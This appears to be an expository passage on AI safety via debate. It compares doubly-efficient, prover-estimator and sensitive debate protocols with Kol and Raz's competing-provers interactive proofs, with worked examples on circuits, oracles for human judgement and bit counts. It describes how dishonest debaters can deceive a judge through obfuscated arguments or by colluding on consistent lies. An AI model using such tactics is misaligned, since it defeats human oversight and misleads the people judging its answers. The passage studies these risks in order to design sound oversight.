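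Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. Alaska's advocate objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bali's advocate replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to assess the last point, the one the other side can't answer, and doesn't need to know everything about both places.

In their theoretical analysis, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Debate can then settle every problem in PSPACE, for the same reason that the board games of Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz can. But the honest debater may need exponentially many steps, which no real AI system could carry out.

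*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this requirement for polynomial-time computations. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In one of the paper's protocols, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

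This protocol relies on cross-examination. The judge may read selected parts of the transcript, and she and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. With a language model, this only requires running the same model again without the earlier messages. Without cross-examination, the debaters find the disputed step by repeatedly halving the computation, much as in refereed delegation, except that one debater states the contents of memory at the midpoint and the other picks the half it disputes.

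### Bits exchanged and bits read

Debate and Kol and Raz's protocol both set two powerful parties against each other before a weak one, but they differ in most other respects:

| | Kol and Raz | Doubly-efficient debate with cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | a Boolean circuit that the verifier knows | a step-by-step procedure that may ask for human judgements |
| Input | the verifier needs one value of its low-degree extension | the judge can look up any part |
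| Messages | private questions and replies | a shared transcript, plus questions to separate copies |
| Who finds the error | the verifier, with random tests | the opposing debater |
| What the bounds count | all bits exchanged | the judge's time and her queries to human judgement |
| Probability of error | at most 1/log(s) | zero, if people always answer the same question the same way |

Kol and Raz's provers never see each other's replies, so the verifier has to find any mistake herself. In a debate, the opponent reads the argument and finds mistakes for her.

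The judge therefore needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, call the number of bits she must read the debate query complexity. Take a circuit with 2²⁰ gates. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 23 bits: the 20 that name the gate, and one each for the claimed values of the gate and its two inputs. If the first debater lied about the output, such a gate must exist, because if every value followed from its inputs, every value would be correct.

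The transcript holds a value for every gate, or 1,048,576 bits, and Kol and Raz would count all of them. The number of bits in this debate grows in proportion to the circuit's size, while the number in their protocol grows only as d^(1/r) · polylog(s). At this circuit size, though, the debate uses fewer bits than their protocol. Their reply format allows about 265,000 bits for a polynomial in one variable here, so four such polynomials could take more bits than the whole transcript.

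The number of bits the judge reads is also linked to circuit lower bounds, like the number of bits exchanged in Kol and Raz's second proposed use. If someone proved that the judge must read at least log n + 6 bits for some problem whose solutions are easy to check, then circuits for that problem would need at least 8n gates. The best bound the paper cites is about 5n.

### Human judgement as an oracle

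When a researcher asks an AI system to review the studies on caffeine and learning, someone must judge whether each study has a clear flaw. A person can make that judgement, but the researcher has no circuit that computes it. Debate theorists therefore represent human judgement by an oracle, a black box that answers queries but whose inner workings no one may use. A theorem relativises if it remains true when every party and the computation itself can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) quote the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, which holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

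Kol and Raz's proof appears to fail this test. Suppose a circuit has AND gates, OR gates and gates that query the oracle. The AND and OR gates cause no difficulty, because the arithmetic that replaces them also works outside the grid, at the random points the verifier tests.

An oracle, however, answers only questions written in bits. Its answers have a low-degree extension too, but a value of that polynomial outside the grid generally depends on every answer. For a question of 20 bits, the verifier might need about a million answers, and for a line of text she would need more than anyone could collect. She therefore can't do the final calculation in sum-check.

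This is an inference from Kol and Raz's construction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in the 2023 paper that Feige and Kilian's algebraic techniques, on which Kol and Raz built, don't relativise. The inference applies only to this proof, and another protocol might achieve the same bounds with an oracle.

Part of the protocol would still work. Each layer is a string of bits whatever its gates do, so it has a low-degree extension, and the verifier can compare the provers' claims about it. She could search for the disputed layers as before and would have difficulty only in the last round, when she has to check the gates.

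Pointing to a single disputed step carries over easily to AI debate. If that step is a question to the oracle, the judge asks a person. Doubly-efficient debate can therefore check any polynomial-time procedure with a fixed number of human judgements, however long the procedure is.

People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol for judgements that vary from person to person. A debater might state that 75% of people would find a certain study flawed. If its opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people and checks whether the share is close to 75%. The protocol is efficient only if small shifts in all these percentages don't change the final answer much. The sample size doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, but with the constants in the printed protocol it is in the millions, even for a procedure that asks only one question.

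### One prover instead of two

A single prover can't always replace two debaters when the computation uses an oracle. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. Suppose the output depends on a million oracle answers and would change if any one of them did. A prover could falsify one answer, and the verifier would have to check nearly all of them to find it, but an opponent could point to it.

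Chen and colleagues nevertheless want to avoid debate, because it requires two equally capable models with a proper incentive to oppose each other, and at least one of them must tell the truth. They show that one prover is enough in two special cases.

In one case, the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. If it tolerates errors in 1% of the answers, a lying prover has to falsify more than 1% of them to change the output, and 300 random checks will find a false answer with probability about 95%. The full protocol also has to establish that the prover asked the oracle the right questions, since later questions may depend on earlier answers.

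In the other case, the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial, and the verifier can query it outside the grid, as Kol and Raz's method would need. One query is then enough, but the protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

Chen and colleagues think robustness is natural for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion shouldn't depend on a few of their answers. Where a judgement isn't robust, they suggest asking several people and taking the majority view. But this hardly helps with their own example, a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If five people read each of 1,000 passages, three false answers about one passage are enough to change the verdict. The verifier would have to check more than 3,000 of the 5,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those three.

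### Where the honest side comes from

Kol and Raz assume that one prover follows the protocol. The theorems on doubly-efficient debate have the same form, since they guarantee that an honest debater can beat any opponent. Neither result shows whether training would produce an honest debater.

Irving and colleagues base their hope on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical question and offer one small experiment, in which an image classifier had to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels. This result is encouraging, but sentences can mislead in more ways than pixels can.

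Kol and Raz's theorem can apply even if neither prover cares about the truth, as long as the provers have opposite interests. Suppose the verifier assigns one prover to each answer and rewards only the winner. The prover assigned the correct answer can win with probability at least 1 − 1/log(s) by following the protocol, whatever its opponent does. Because one prover's gain is the other's loss, the verifier gets the right answer at least that often if both play as well as possible.

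Canetti and colleagues similarly note in *Refereed Learning* that such protocols often seem to keep their guarantees when both provers are strategic and have opposing goals. The argument fails if the provers can gain by cooperating. Irving and colleagues therefore advise against rewarding both debaters for appearing honest, since the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

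The provers must also be able to find their best strategy. In Kol and Raz's protocol, this is easy for the honest prover, which evaluates the whole circuit and answers truthfully without looking for its opponent's mistake. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater can repeat the computation and compare every step. But when an argument is too long to write out in full, debaters can divide a claim into smaller claims and examine only one of them further, which gives a dishonest debater a new way to win.

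Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with prime numbers. A fast test shows that the product of two very large primes isn't prime, but finding its factors is so hard that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false. The opponent knows this, but neither debater can tell which one. Arguments like this, called obfuscated arguments, also came up in early experiments with debate.

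Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring the whole argument in writing. Prover-estimator debate instead allows the opponent to be uncertain. One debater, the prover, divides the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then has to pick a part whose estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part.

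In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99% chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is, so it will probably pick a range that contains none. The estimate is then off by only one percentage point, so the prover's reward is small. In general, the estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover if each claim has few parts.

However, the protocol also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion. The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects this. The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions.

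*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that works for every individual question. The opponent may either show that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate, or pick a part at random for closer examination. Suppose a debater claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when most of the 99 don't. At least 17 of the 66 claims must then be false, so a random choice among them finds a false one with a probability of at least 1/4. If the debater had claimed only 50 supporting papers, only one of those claims might be false, and the probability could be as low as 1/50.

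If claims like the 66-paper one are stacked five levels deep, one debate has at least a 1/4⁵ chance of exposing a lie, or 1 in 1,024. About 3,100 debates would have a 95% chance of exposing it, while a full check would cover 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Classical algebraic methods, including Kol and Raz's, avoid this limit by using the inner workings of the computation. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could adapt methods of this kind to human judgement, because this would require something like reading its code.

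### Which papers cite Kol and Raz

Irving and colleagues got the idea for debate from studying amplification, not from Kol and Raz's work. Amplification is a related method in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones for an AI system to answer. Their 2018 paper on debate cites neither Kol and Raz nor Feige and Kilian.

The November 2023 version of the paper on doubly-efficient debate cites Feige and Kilian as well as Goldwasser and colleagues, but not Kol and Raz. The July 2026 version of the paper on prover-estimator debate and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* both cite Feige and Kilian as well as Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, but not Kol and Raz. *Debate is efficient with your time* and *How to Avoid Debate* do not cite Kol and Raz either.

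*Refereed Learning* (Canetti and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) cites Kol and Raz as one of the sources of its competing-provers model. It studies a verifier who wants to know which of two AI models is more accurate, for example at predicting how proteins interact. Learning the correct answer in even one case may take an expensive experiment. With two competing provers, one of them honest, the verifier needs only one such experiment.

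Kol and Raz's protocol has to establish the sum of a function over 2^d points, much as sum-check does. One prover states the total and the sums over two halves of the points, and the other picks a half whose sum is false. They repeat this on the chosen half until one point remains, and the verifier checks the function's value there herself. This takes d rounds, but the function doesn't have to be a polynomial.
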